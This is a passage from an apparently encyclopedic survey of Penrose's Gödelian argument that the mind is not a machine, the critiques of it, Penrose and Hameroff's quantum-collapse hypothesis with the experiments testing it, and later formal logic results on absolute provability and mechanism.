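For example, A might run C_q(n), record every state, and halt if a state recurs. This is sound, because a computation that returns to an earlier state must repeat forever. When A is applied to its own computation, it simulates itself simulating itself, and so on, and its record keeps growing without any state recurring. A keeps searching for a repeated state even though we know it will never find one.

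Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows a fact that A never establishes. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Nine people reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* for the online journal *Psyche* in 1995, and Penrose pointed out in his reply that none of them disputed this conclusion. Gödel had said essentially the same in 1951, and had left open that mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

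### An algorithm that nobody could check

Penrose found this possibility far-fetched. He argued that if mathematicians followed an algorithm, it would consist of axioms and rules of inference. They would see that the axioms were true and would hardly rely on a rule they found dubious, so they would know that the whole algorithm was sound.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that this failed to take AI seriously, because the algorithm might simulate an entire brain, taking in a statement and eventually outputting "yes" or "no". We can always turn such a program into a formal system, but its rules may be as complicated as the brain itself. A mathematician can check every line of a proof but still be unable to check a program that describes how billions of neurons produced it.

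Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have produced the algorithm. It would have to settle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, such as whether those axioms are consistent, and no such question affected our ancestors' survival. He suggested that selection had instead favoured a general capacity for understanding. His argument is a good reason to doubt that we evolved a special-purpose theorem prover, but it doesn't show that the general capacity can't be computed. Selection did not favour calculus either, yet people learn it with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

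His last reason concerned robots. If engineers built robot mathematicians by known methods, such as neural networks and simulated evolution, the robots might be too complicated for anyone to understand. But people would still understand the methods, and could in principle use them to construct a formal system that generates every statement the robots would regard as established beyond doubt. The robots could then reason about that system. In the book, Penrose presents this argument as a dialogue between an inventor, Albert Imperator, and his robot, the Mathematically Justified Cybersystem. The robot goes mad after concluding that it could exist only if God had planted a divine algorithm in it through the random elements in its construction.

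### The new argument of 1994

The dialogue contains a new argument that, according to Penrose, almost all the reviewers missed. Chalmers, the exception, restated it without the robots. In the version below, "I am F" is short for "the formal system F captures all the mathematical reasoning available to me".

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound. On this supposition, then, F is sound.
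3. Let F′ be F together with the extra assumption "I am F". On the supposition, this assumption is true, and adding a truth to a sound system gives another sound system. So F′ is sound.
4. A sound system is consistent, so its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
6. But I have just inferred G(F′) from the supposition that I am F. If F captures all my reasoning, F′ captures everything that I can infer from this supposition. So F′ does prove G(F′).
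7. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same argument applies to every other formal system.

Steps 1 and 2 imply that G(F) is true, but I reached that conclusion using the premise "I am F", which F does not contain. I can prove more than F without contradiction if I use an extra premise. The contradiction appears only when the system also includes that premise, which is why the argument needs F′.

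Putnam had objected to Lucas that nobody may be able to tell whether a complicated system is consistent. In the new argument, I infer that F is sound from the supposition that it captures my reasoning and from my confidence in that reasoning. Nobody has to examine F, so it doesn't matter how long or obscure the program is. The argument would also rule out the machine that Gödel had described to Wang, which matches us and which we might discover by experience. Chalmers took the argument to show, at most, that I could not *know* that I am F. Penrose insisted on the stronger conclusion that I could not be F, provided that F is a system we could know.

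Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws of the earlier ones, but he remarked that it seemed to work by magic and asked why F couldn't carry out the same reasoning.

### Trusting one's own reasoning

His answer was that the fault lies in step 2. Following a suggestion by another of the reviewers, Daryl McCullough, Chalmers proved that anyone who is certain of their own consistency falls into a contradiction, whether or not they are a computer. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where a belief is something I hold with complete certainty. The proof assumes that I can do ordinary arithmetic, and also that:

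- if I can establish A, I can establish B(A)
- I know that I believe whatever follows by a step of logic from my other beliefs
- I know that if I believe A, I believe that I believe it
- I am certain that I do not believe a contradiction.

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D for which I can prove

D ↔ not B(D).

Suppose that I believe D. Then I also believe "not B(D)", which follows from D. By the third assumption, I believe B(D), so I believe a contradiction. But I am certain that I believe no contradiction, so I conclude that I do not believe D. By the equivalence, this establishes D. By the first assumption, I can then establish that I do believe D.

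This proof does not refer to a program or a formal system. Penrose had attributed the contradiction in his argument to the supposition "I am F", but certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even without that supposition. Chalmers concluded that our reasoning may be sound but that we cannot be certain of this.

McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary experiment. Probes in a person's brain read their beliefs and light a "yes" lamp or a "no" lamp accordingly. The experimenter asks whether the "no" lamp will light. If the person believes that it won't, it lights, and the belief is false. If they believe that it will, the "yes" lamp lights instead, and that belief is false too. A person with only true beliefs therefore forms no belief either way, and the "no" lamp stays dark. But someone who is certain of having only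 true beliefs can follow this reasoning too. However hard they think, they will conclude that the "no" lamp stays dark, and so make it light.

Penrose replied that trusting oneself is harmless if the trust covers only a limited kind of statement. He had restricted his argument to what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never halts. A being that asserted every true P-sentence and nothing else could consistently regard all its assertions as true. The sentence D is not a P-sentence in this case, so the being would never have to assert it.

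The restriction removes the paradox for that being, which is not a computer. But step 3 requires me to trust everything I infer from "I am F", a supposition that is not a P-sentence, so trusting my plain assertions about programs is not enough. If I also trust these inferences, a mechanist can fairly ask what entitles me to do so, because a computer with the same confidence in itself would follow Penrose's steps and conclude that it was not the computer it actually was. Logicians have since analysed formal versions of the argument to find out what restrictions it can survive.

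### Mistakes and "unassailable" truth

Others doubted that mathematicians are sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought nobody in their right mind would suppose they are. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, recalls that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map contained an error that nobody published for eleven years.

Penrose had tried to deal with such cases by setting aside slips that mathematicians can correct and considering only what they hold to be "unassailably" true. In the book, a star marks the unassailable statements of a robot mathematician, hence the title of the review. McDermott asked what corresponds to the star in real life. It can't be publication in a good journal, or even a hundred years in print uncorrected, since some errors have lasted longer. If "unassailable" meant provable in some fixed system, Gödel's theorem would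 apply to it. McDermott could not see how the term could be "both informal and guaranteed accurate", as Penrose wanted.

McDermott also pointed out that a program can follow its own rules perfectly while printing nonsense. A simple program could take any statement P and print "P and not P". Its output would be contradictory even though the rules for moving the computer from one state to the next were consistent. So if someone convinced McDermott that a program described his own thinking, he would have no reason to believe that all its conclusions were true.

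Penrose answered that he was concerned with what mathematicians can in principle see to be true. He argued that they can correct their errors because there is an objective standard of proof, and people can usually tell, with enough time and effort, whether an argument meets it. He embraced the conflict that McDermott had noticed, because he thought that understanding must go beyond computation if this standard is reliable and no set of rules captures it, and he held that both are true. He added that science depends on mathematics and would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound.

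That last point doesn't count against McDermott, who was not attacking mathematics. A community can hold a few false beliefs at any time and still produce reliable results. Penrose himself raised the more serious difficulty that mathematicians could be computers striving for an ideal that no computer reaches, and he asked how mere computers could have access to it. One answer is that they only need to approach it. The program described earlier, which guesses that every program runs forever and withdraws each guess that turns out to be wrong, gets ever closer to a set of truths that no program can list.

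In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose had also argued that one could filter out a robot's random errors by simulating every possible version of the robot and its surroundings and taking a majority vote. McDermott replied that human mathematicians depend on each other, and perhaps on a third-grade teacher, so the simulation would have to include all these people. He thought it would have to run billions of universes, and that nobody could be sure of finding the mathematicians in them, let alone know that the result was sound.

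Feferman's criticisms were more technical. Penrose had often used ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency and which Gödel assumed for half of his first theorem. Penrose had claimed that saying a system is ω-consistent is equivalent to saying that some computation never halts, but Feferman showed that ω-consistency has a more complicated logical form. Penrose had also claimed that if F is consistent, it stays consistent when we add G(F) as an axiom. This fails when F is Peano arithmetic together with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This F is consistent, but adding G(F) lets us prove that F is consistent, and hence that Peano arithmetic is, which contradicts the false axiom.

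Penrose accepted these corrections and said that the argument needed only ordinary consistency. Feferman agreed that the errors did not undermine the main argument, though he quoted an earlier critic's complaint of "slapdash scholarship". Like Penrose, he found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and not by mechanically searching through all possible ones. But the Gödelian argument did not strengthen his conviction.

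### Why the brain would need new physics

In quantum theory, a physical system can be in a *superposition*, a state that combines several alternatives, such as a particle being here and being there. The theory has two rules for how such a state changes. Until the system is measured, the state follows Schrödinger's equation, which a computer can solve as accurately as we like. When someone measures the system, the superposition collapses at random to one of the alternatives. A computer with a source of random numbers can reproduce the probabilities, and random choices would not explain mathematical insight. So if the brain does something non-computable, neither rule can account for it.

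Penrose proposed that a future theory will replace the random collapse in quantum mechanics with a physical process whose outcome follows a definite rule that no program can carry out. Such a rule is logically consistent. For example, a toy universe could contain one lamp, which shines at step n exactly if program number n eventually halts. This rule fixes the lamp's whole history, but no program can compute that history.

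This rule would not be enough for Penrose. Turing had described "oracle machines", computers with an extra device that determines whether any ordinary program halts. These machines cannot solve their own halting problem, and a Gödelian argument applies to them as it does to computers. Penrose accepted that the missing theory must go beyond oracle machines too, and beyond a long series of still stronger ones, and wrote that this leads into "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic". McCullough argued that if scientists could define mathematically what an ideal brain would find unassailable, they could construct a sentence like D for it. Penrose's reasoning would then rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, computable or not. Penrose rejects the view that the mind is beyond science, but McCullough thought Penrose's argument supported it.

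The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin denied that Gödel's theorem has any consequences for physics. Physical theories must explain how bodies move, including the fingers of a mathematician at a keyboard. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, observes that Penrose could not understand a question that took 100 millennia to pronounce, so the number of conversations anyone could have with him is finite. A program could therefore contain a table of his replies at every point in every conversation. The program would be impossibly large in practice, but it would match his behaviour exactly without understanding anything.

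A table could, in principle, reproduce the finite number of answers a person gives. Penrose was tempted to respond to this objection simply with "be reasonable!" He argued that a table could also reproduce astronomers' finite observations of the solar system, yet people still infer laws of motion from them. He added that the table would need to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and that whoever filled it in would need to understand mathematics to get the answers right.

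Penrose is right that finite evidence can support a theory. But astronomers infer a law because it predicts where the planets will be, and Penrose had no such law. His point about filling in the table explains why nobody could write the program without already knowing the answers. Maudlin's objection requires only that such a program exist, which Penrose's point doesn't rule out. Like Lucas's argument against mechanism, Penrose's applies to an idealised person who could answer infinitely many questions.

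Maudlin also thought that the word "computational" hid a gap in the argument between the two halves of *Shadows of the Mind*. A computer can calculate the planets' orbits, although the planets do not calculate them. Similarly, mathematicians might understand proofs without following an algorithm, even if every particle in their brains obeys laws that a computer can simulate. Gödel's theorem would apply to the simulation's mathematical output only if someone could prove that output sound, and a description of every particle in Penrose's brain would be too long for him to read. A larger brain might be able to read it, but that brain would need its own, longer simulation.

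### Gravity, collapse and microtubules

Penrose had reasons from physics, as well as from logic, for wanting a new theory of collapse. According to general relativity, mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two places would therefore put space-time into a superposition of two shapes, and he argued that such a state is unstable. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Both estimated how long the superposition lasts before it collapses:

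τ = ħ / E.

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. E is larger when the objects are heavier and the arrangements are further apart, so collapse happens sooner. For a collapse to take a fortieth of a second, E would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, hollow tubes made of the protein tubulin that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transporting material. In the theory he and Penrose developed, orchestrated objective reduction, tubulin molecules across thousands of neurons enter a shared superposition of different shapes. When enough mass has moved, the superposition collapses, and the resulting shapes alter the strengths of the connections between neurons. Penrose explained that the non-computable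 element would lie in which state the collapse produces, and not necessarily in when it occurs. He admitted that his reasons for expecting a theory of gravity and quantum mechanics to be non-computable were "far from conclusive".

The biology attracted immediate criticism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the neuroscientist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm, and its proteins too floppy, for quantum effects to matter. Penrose agreed that it would be extraordinarily difficult to keep microtubules in a shared quantum state and carry that state from one neuron to another. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that colchicine, a drug for gout, breaks up microtubules without affecting patients' minds. Penrose and Hameroff wrote a joint reply. On colchicine, Penrose answered that little of it reaches the brain and that most microtubules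 in neurons are stable enough to resist it. Chalmers asked why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computations do.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long a superposition could last in a microtubule at the temperature of the brain. A superposition loses its quantum character when it interacts with surrounding molecules, a process called decoherence. He found that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas the brain events that matter for thought take thousandths or tenths of a second. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had analysed a superposition whose parts were much further apart than those in their theory. Their own calculation gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. To reach the times they needed, they also had to assume that ordered water and charged layers around the microtubules shield them from disturbance,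 and experimenters would have to find this shielding in living neurons.

The evidence from anaesthetics is less direct. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, took on average 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules play some part in how the anaesthetic works. But they do many ordinary jobs in a neuron, and the experiment didn't measure quantum states.

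### Searching for collapse underground

Physicists have tested a version of the collapse theory more directly. Penrose proposed a lifetime for superpositions but no equation for how they collapse. Diósi proposed an equation in which random noise causes the collapse. The noise would also jostle every charged particle slightly, making it give off radiation. An experiment can look for this radiation without putting anything large into a superposition.

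The amount of radiation depends on a length called R₀, the width of the small region over which the theory spreads each particle's mass. The theory needs this spread because if particles were perfect points, the energy E would be infinite and superpositions would collapse instantly. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and stronger radiation. Physicists can either leave R₀ open for experiments to limit or, as Penrose suggested, set it equal to the distance over which an atomic nucleus in the material spreads. In a cold germanium crystal, this is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

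In 2021 a team at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under a mountain that blocks most cosmic rays, published a search with a germanium detector behind copper and lead shielding. The detector recorded 576 events in the chosen range of energies, and the team had expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, explain that this was not compelling evidence of collapse and that it implied a minimum value for R₀ about eleven times larger than Penrose's suggestion. By their formula, his value would have produced about 140,000 extra events. Two later experiments raised the minimum further:

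| Experiment | Material | Data collected | Photon energies | R₀ must exceed (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | germanium | about 62 days | 1.0–3.8 MeV | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 (corrected 2023) | enriched germanium | 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 keV | 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |
| XENONnT, 2026 | liquid xenon | 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 keV | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, object to summaries of these results that say "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". The experiments exclude Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's value for R₀. Diósi's equation with a larger R₀ is still consistent with the results, and versions with a different kind of noise might be too. Penrose's formula for the lifetime remains untested, because by itself it predicts no radiation. To test it, physicists would have to put something like a tiny mirror into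 a superposition of two positions, shield it from heat and other disturbances, and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose helped propose such an experiment, but it is beyond current techniques.

None of these experiments tests non-computability. Diósi's collapse is random, so a computer with random numbers can simulate it, and detecting the radiation would have supported a theory with no non-computable element. Long-lived quantum states in microtubules would not show non-computability either, since a computer can also simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, however slowly. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists "beyond Turing computability" and "quantum properties" as separate objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious.

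Penrose conceded that no experiment could show directly that the physical world is non-computable. He compared the problem to that of determinism. Nobody can observe determinism, but physicists can prove mathematically that Newton's theory is deterministic, test the theory's other predictions, and accept determinism as part of a successful theory. He hoped to establish non-computability in the same way. This approach is reasonable, but it requires a theory with a precise non-computable law, and in 1996 he acknowledged that nobody had found one yet.

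### Penrose on artificial intelligence

Penrose thinks a computer could not even behave like a conscious person, and he distinguishes this from the view that it could do so without being conscious. He predicted in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would eventually reveal a computer's lack of genuine understanding, at least in most cases. As evidence, he cited a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood. Some were easy for people who understood the position but hard for computers, and others were the reverse. The results separated the people from the computers almost completely.

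In interviews as late as 2025, Penrose maintained that computers do not understand what they are doing and that AI running on them will not be conscious. His objection is to computation, so it does not rule out understanding or consciousness in an artificial device that used the non-computable physics he believes the brain uses. His prediction about questioning is easier to test than the physics, because it concerns computers' observable behaviour. But the results of such tests would neither confirm nor refute his claim about what an idealised mathematician could do in principle.

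## What logicians have proved about the arguments, since 1985

Lucas, Penrose and their critics argued about what an idealised mathematician could prove, but they never agreed on rules for the word "prove". In 1985 the logician William Reinhardt proposed axioms for absolute provability, meaning provability by such a mathematician. These axioms made it possible to prove that the usual assumptions about the mathematical mind do not imply that it outdoes every machine.

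### Axioms for "absolutely provable"

Reinhardt (1985), in *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory*, added a symbol to the language of arithmetic that turns any sentence φ into the sentence "φ is intuitively provable". Later authors usually write this as Kφ. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* gives four basic principles:

1. Kφ, if φ is a truth of logic. The idealised mind can prove every truth of logic.
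2. If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ. It can prove whatever follows by a step of logic from things it can prove.
3. Kφ → φ. Whatever it can prove is true.
4. Kφ → KKφ. If it can prove something, it can prove that it can.

Epistemic arithmetic, or EA, combines these principles with the axioms of PA, extends the induction axioms to formulas containing K, and adds that all of these principles and axioms are absolutely provable. For every sentence φ, the mind can therefore prove that if it can prove φ, then φ is true, which is the kind of self-trust Penrose relied on.

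EA cannot express the claim that some machine matches the mind, because the claim is about all arithmetical sentences at once and K, like "not", attaches to one sentence at a time. The system EAT therefore adds a truth predicate T. One rule for T is that "A or B" is true exactly when A is true or B is true. In EAT one can write "for every arithmetical sentence x, the sentence Kx is true if and only if F proves x", abbreviated K = F. To avoid paradox, T applies only to sentences that do not contain T.

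It might seem simpler to treat K as a property of code numbers, like Prov. But then the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence D for which

D ↔ not K(⌜D⌝).

Chalmers used a sentence of this kind against Penrose. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that it leads to a contradiction here too. Nobody can construct D in EA, because K applies to sentences and not to their code numbers.

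Koellner grants the four principles to Lucas and Penrose out of charity, so they need not describe a real person. The more the idealised mind can prove, the easier it should be to show that it outdoes every machine, and the more a failure to show this counts against their argument.

Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in EAT, using the same reasoning Gödel had given informally. The remaining question is whether EAT can also prove the half Lucas argued for, that no machine matches the mind.

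### Knowing that you are a machine, and knowing which one

Reinhardt distinguished three claims that a mechanist might make. All the formal systems are numbered, and F_e is the system with number e. The symbol ∃e means "there is a number e such that".

| Claim | In symbols | Status in EAT |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the mind. | ∃e (K = F_e) | consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mind can prove that some machine matches it. | K ∃e (K = F_e) | consistent (Carlson) |
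| There is a particular machine that the mind can prove to match it. | ∃e K (K = F_e) | contradictory (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims differ only in the order of "there is" and "it is provable that", but the order changes the meaning. Similarly, before a lottery draw, everyone knows that some ticket will win, yet nobody knows which one.

To derive the contradiction, suppose that M is a particular system and that the mind can prove K = M. Let G be the Gödel sentence of M, so that arithmetic proves that G holds if and only if M does not prove G.

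1. The mind can prove that if G is absolutely provable, then G is true. It can also prove that M proves only what is absolutely provable. So it can prove that if M proves G, then G is true.
2. G is equivalent to "M does not prove G". So the mind can prove that if M proves G, then M does not prove G. By logic, it can prove that M does not prove G.
3. G follows from this, so the mind can prove G.
4. M matches the mind, so M proves G.
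5. But in step 2 the mind proved that M does not prove G, and whatever it proves is true. This is a contradiction.

Benacerraf had reached a similar conclusion informally in 1967. Reinhardt also proved a one-sided version. If the mind can prove that a system captures at least everything absolutely provable, it can never prove that the system is consistent.

Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted mechanism may have been thinking of an argument like the one above. That argument shows that the mind cannot prove any machine to be its equal. The argument would refute mechanism only if the mind could identify any machine that was its equal.

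### Why the axioms cannot rule out a matching machine

Reinhardt's theorem that a matching machine is consistent with EAT has a short proof. It is enough to find one interpretation in which EAT's axioms are true and a matching machine exists. Such an interpretation reads Kφ as "EAT proves φ, and φ is true". Principle 3 then holds trivially, and the other principles are easy to check. The check for principle 4, for example, uses the fact that whenever EAT proves φ, it also proves Kφ.

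All the axioms of EAT are therefore true on this interpretation, and so are all its theorems, because deduction preserves truth. The condition "and φ is true" excludes none of them, so K applies to exactly the theorems of EAT. A program can list those theorems, so the mind on this interpretation is a machine, yet it satisfies every principle that Koellner granted to Lucas and Penrose.

We could instead interpret Kφ as "φ is true", so that the mind knows every arithmetical truth. The four principles still hold, but no machine matches this mind, because no program lists exactly the truths of arithmetic. So EAT cannot prove that the mind is a machine either.

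Anyone who wants to prove that no machine matches the mind must add another principle. An obvious candidate is that the idealised mind can determine, for any formal system, whether it is consistent. No program can do this, so the principle would refute mechanism, but anyone who adopts it has assumed the conclusion. Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show how strong the principle is. Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a certain checkable test. Therefore, if PA is sound, adding the hypothesis to it gives a consistent system if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner's paper appeared in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, and so nobody knew whether this system was consistent. Anyone could write down the system's Gödel sentence, but that did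 not help to settle the question.

It is much harder to show that the mind could also know that it is a machine. On the interpretation above, K covers only what EAT proves, and EAT does not prove that some machine matches the mind. If we add this claim to the axioms and interpret K using the enlarged system, we have to show that the new axiom is true before we can conclude that all the system's theorems are true. But the argument is then circular, because the new axiom is the claim that a program can list what falls under K, and we believed that only because the theorems were all true.

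Reinhardt left this case as a conjecture, which Timothy Carlson proved in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). Alexander explains in *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013) that Carlson divided knowledge into levels, and that his proof needed both deep results about ordinals and induction just beyond ε₀, the ordinal Gentzen had used to prove PA consistent. Alexander proved a weaker theorem by elementary means, with induction only up to ω × ω. He showed that a truthful agent whose knowledge is "generic", in a technical sense, can learn that it is truthful and remain truthful. Such knowledge can include the fact that the agent is some machine.

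A machine can know its own code or know that everything it knows is true, but not both. "Knowing" a sentence here means listing it. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) constructs a machine that knows its own code, using a theorem of Kleene's that lets a program refer to its own code, as a Python program that prints its own text does. The machine lists the statement that it knows exactly what the program with a certain code number lists, and that number is in fact the machine's own. Everything it lists is true, but it cannot list the general principle that everything it knows is true, because the five steps above would then lead to a contradiction.

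### Doubts about the idealised mind

Several logicians doubt that "absolutely provable" picks out a definite collection of sentences. Avron quotes George Boolos, who found it unclear what it would mean for the human mind to be a finite machine, and Timothy Williamson, who called Gödel's generic use of "the human mind" "dangerously misleading". Avron adds that authors use "the human mind" and "a human mind" interchangeably. The difference doesn't matter if all idealised minds can prove the same theorems. Penrose thought they could, on the grounds that an argument that convinces one mathematician will convince another who fully understands it. That is at best an empirical claim, and Avron points out that Penrose's own argument is a counterexample, since he and Lucas accept it but almost every logician rejects it.

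Avron also thinks that Gödel's disjunction has little mathematical content. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no formal system proves exactly the arithmetical truths. Therefore, for any set S of arithmetical sentences, either S is not the set of truths or no formal system proves exactly the sentences in S. Gödel's disjunction is the case where S is what human beings can prove. The disjunction is just as valid if S is what machines can prove, or what at least one sound system can prove. It is informative about people only if "what human beings can prove" is a well-defined set, and Avron sees no reason to think it is.

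Koellner shares some of these doubts. He believes that the idealisation already goes wrong in the first principle, under which the mind knows truths of logic too long for anyone to read. He compares entering the debate to entering Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one has accepted an implausible scenario.

These doubts are a more serious problem for the disjunction than for the consistency theorems. The disjunction is a claim about K, so it is only as definite as K is. The consistency theorems show that Lucas's conclusion does not follow from certain premises. Showing this requires only one interpretation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and the theorems of EAT, which form a definite set, provide one. The result therefore holds even if human provability is vague.

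### Penrose's new argument and the Liar

EAT cannot express the argument that Penrose published in 1994, which derives a contradiction from the supposition "I am F". The argument requires everything provable in F′ to be true, including its axiom "I am F". When written out in EAT, that sentence contains the truth predicate, so EAT does not allow the predicate to be applied to it. Penrose needs a *type-free* truth predicate, one that applies to sentences about truth. He also needs absolute provability to be a property of sentences that one can generalise about, and to apply to sentences about absolute provability.

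A type-free truth predicate makes it possible to construct the Liar, a sentence λ for which

λ ↔ not T(⌜λ⌝).

In ordinary language, λ is "This sentence is not true."

The philosopher Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, formalised the argument line by line to see which rules it uses. In the simplest version, K is a property of code numbers and there is no separate truth predicate. It needs the principle that whatever is absolutely provable is true, and the rule that anything we have proved is absolutely provable. Together these lead to the contradiction of Myhill and Montague, as Chalmers had noticed in 1995 and Stewart Shapiro in 2003. Penrose could try to restrict the rules to arithmetical sentences, but then they would not apply to "I am F". He could also divide absolute provability into levels, each covering only sentences about lower levels, but Stern credits Shapiro with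 observing that the same difficulty would then return at every level.

Stern's other version follows a reconstruction by Koellner and introduces the truth predicate explicitly. Among the assumptions it needs are these:

- If φ, then φ is true.
- If φ and "φ → ψ" are both true, then ψ is true.
- An arithmetical sentence is true if and only if it holds. For example, "0 = 1" is true only if 0 = 1.

These rules are inconsistent even without any assumptions about minds or machines. Suppose that λ holds. By the first rule, λ is true, but λ is equivalent to its not being true, which is a contradiction. So λ does not hold, which means that λ is true. Since we have now proved "not λ", it is also true by the first rule. "0 = 1" follows logically from λ and "not λ", so by the second rule it is true as well. By the third rule, 0 = 1.

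Stern also tried restricting the rules for moving from φ to "φ is true" and to "φ is absolutely provable" to sentences that do not mention truth, but the sentence D, which mentions only absolute provability, still produces a contradiction. He concluded that the new argument is "simply incoherent", because it relies on a naive notion of truth or provability. Penrose can derive from contradictory assumptions that he is not F, but he can also derive from them that he is F.

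One possible repair of the argument shows only that I cannot be F and know it, which Reinhardt had already proved. The repair uses the fact that a formal system can verify its own proofs. Having inferred that G(F′) follows from "I am F", I could say that F proves this too, since I was reasoning in F. But this assumes I know that F is the system I am reasoning in. Per Lindström, who also studied the new argument, had joined Benacerraf in doubting that even an idealised mind could tell, for every formal system, whether it is consistent.

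### Koellner's system DTK

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examined Penrose's argument in one of the consistent theories of type-free truth. Solomon Feferman's theory DT has a predicate D for "determinate" sentences, those that can be true or false. All arithmetical sentences are determinate, but the Liar is not. For any sentence φ, if φ is true, then φ holds, but the step from φ to "φ is true" is allowed only when φ is determinate. Koellner's system DTK adds absolute provability, written K, with a similar restriction, so that one can infer Kφ after proving both φ and that φ is determinate.

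Penrose's argument fails in DTK at two steps. He first adds "I am F" to F to form F′, treating the added sentence as a truth. He later treats "if I am F, then G(F′)" as something the mind can prove, and concludes that F must prove it too. Koellner holds that neither sentence is determinate, so neither step is legitimate.

Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK. But if DTK proves no arithmetical falsehoods, it can neither prove nor refute the claim that some machine matches the mind, and the same is true of the claim that some truths are beyond human proof. Koellner showed that strengthening the principles for K does not change this. He also gave reasons to expect the same outcome from other plausible theories of truth, though this has not been proved for all of them. Gödel had hoped that a solution to the paradoxes of self-applicable concepts would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine,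 but DTK offers one such solution without providing that proof.

*Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan, 2022) defends part of the argument. If "I am F" means only that F matches the mind on arithmetical sentences, the claim becomes determinate, and they argue that both of the disputed steps are then legitimate. But this reading weakens the conclusion to the claim that if a system matches the mind on arithmetic, the mind can know some *non*-arithmetical sentence that the system does not prove. Such a sentence uses terms like "absolutely provable", so a program that prints only arithmetic will not print it, however good the program is at arithmetic. The result therefore does not support what Lucas and Penrose claimed about arithmetic.

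Corradini and Galvan accept that a machine that differs from the mind might be better at mathematics. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they add that if a machine proves arithmetical sentences that we cannot know, then we cannot know that the machine is consistent. Their proof wrongly assumes that every consistent system is sound. For example, PA with the denial of Con(PA) added proves a falsehood, which nobody can know, yet anyone who can prove Con(PA) can prove that this system is consistent. Their claim becomes correct if we replace "consistent" with "sound".

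### A proof that the mind is not a machine

A different theory of truth, KF, does yield a proof against mechanism, which Stern (2018) gives in *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* Feferman based KF on Saul Kripke's work, and Tim Maudlin, who criticised Penrose's step from logic to physics, has defended it as the right account of truth. In KF, a true sentence always holds, and if "A or B" is true, then A is true or B is true.

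Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ is not true", and suppose that the mind proves exactly the theorems of some formal system that uses ordinary logic. The system proves "λ or not λ", because ordinary logic proves "A or not A" for every A. Whatever the mind can prove is true, so "λ or not λ" is true, and therefore either λ is true or "not λ" is true. If λ is true, then λ does not hold, because it is equivalent to "λ is not true". If "not λ" is true, then again λ does not hold. Since λ fails to hold in both cases, λ is true. But a true sentence holds, so λ holds. This is a contradiction, so no such formal system matches the mind.

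This proof uses only the fact that the formal system proves "λ or not λ". The same contradiction would arise for a mind that no computer could simulate, as long as it accepted ordinary logic. Stern himself thinks the proof exploits a pathological feature of KF, in which one can prove sentences that are not true. KF proves that the mind is not a machine, but it cannot prove that this conclusion is true. Anyone who accepts KF therefore has a formally valid proof against mechanism, but not much reason to be convinced by it.

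### Can arithmetic prove its own consistency?

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can prove its own consistency if consistency is expressed differently, contrary to what is assumed in the work described so far. He accepts Gödel's second theorem, and his method does not make Con(PA), the usual formula for consistency, provable in PA.

Con(PA) is a single sentence stating that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with a scheme, an infinite series of sentences:

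- 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
- 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
- 2 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on.

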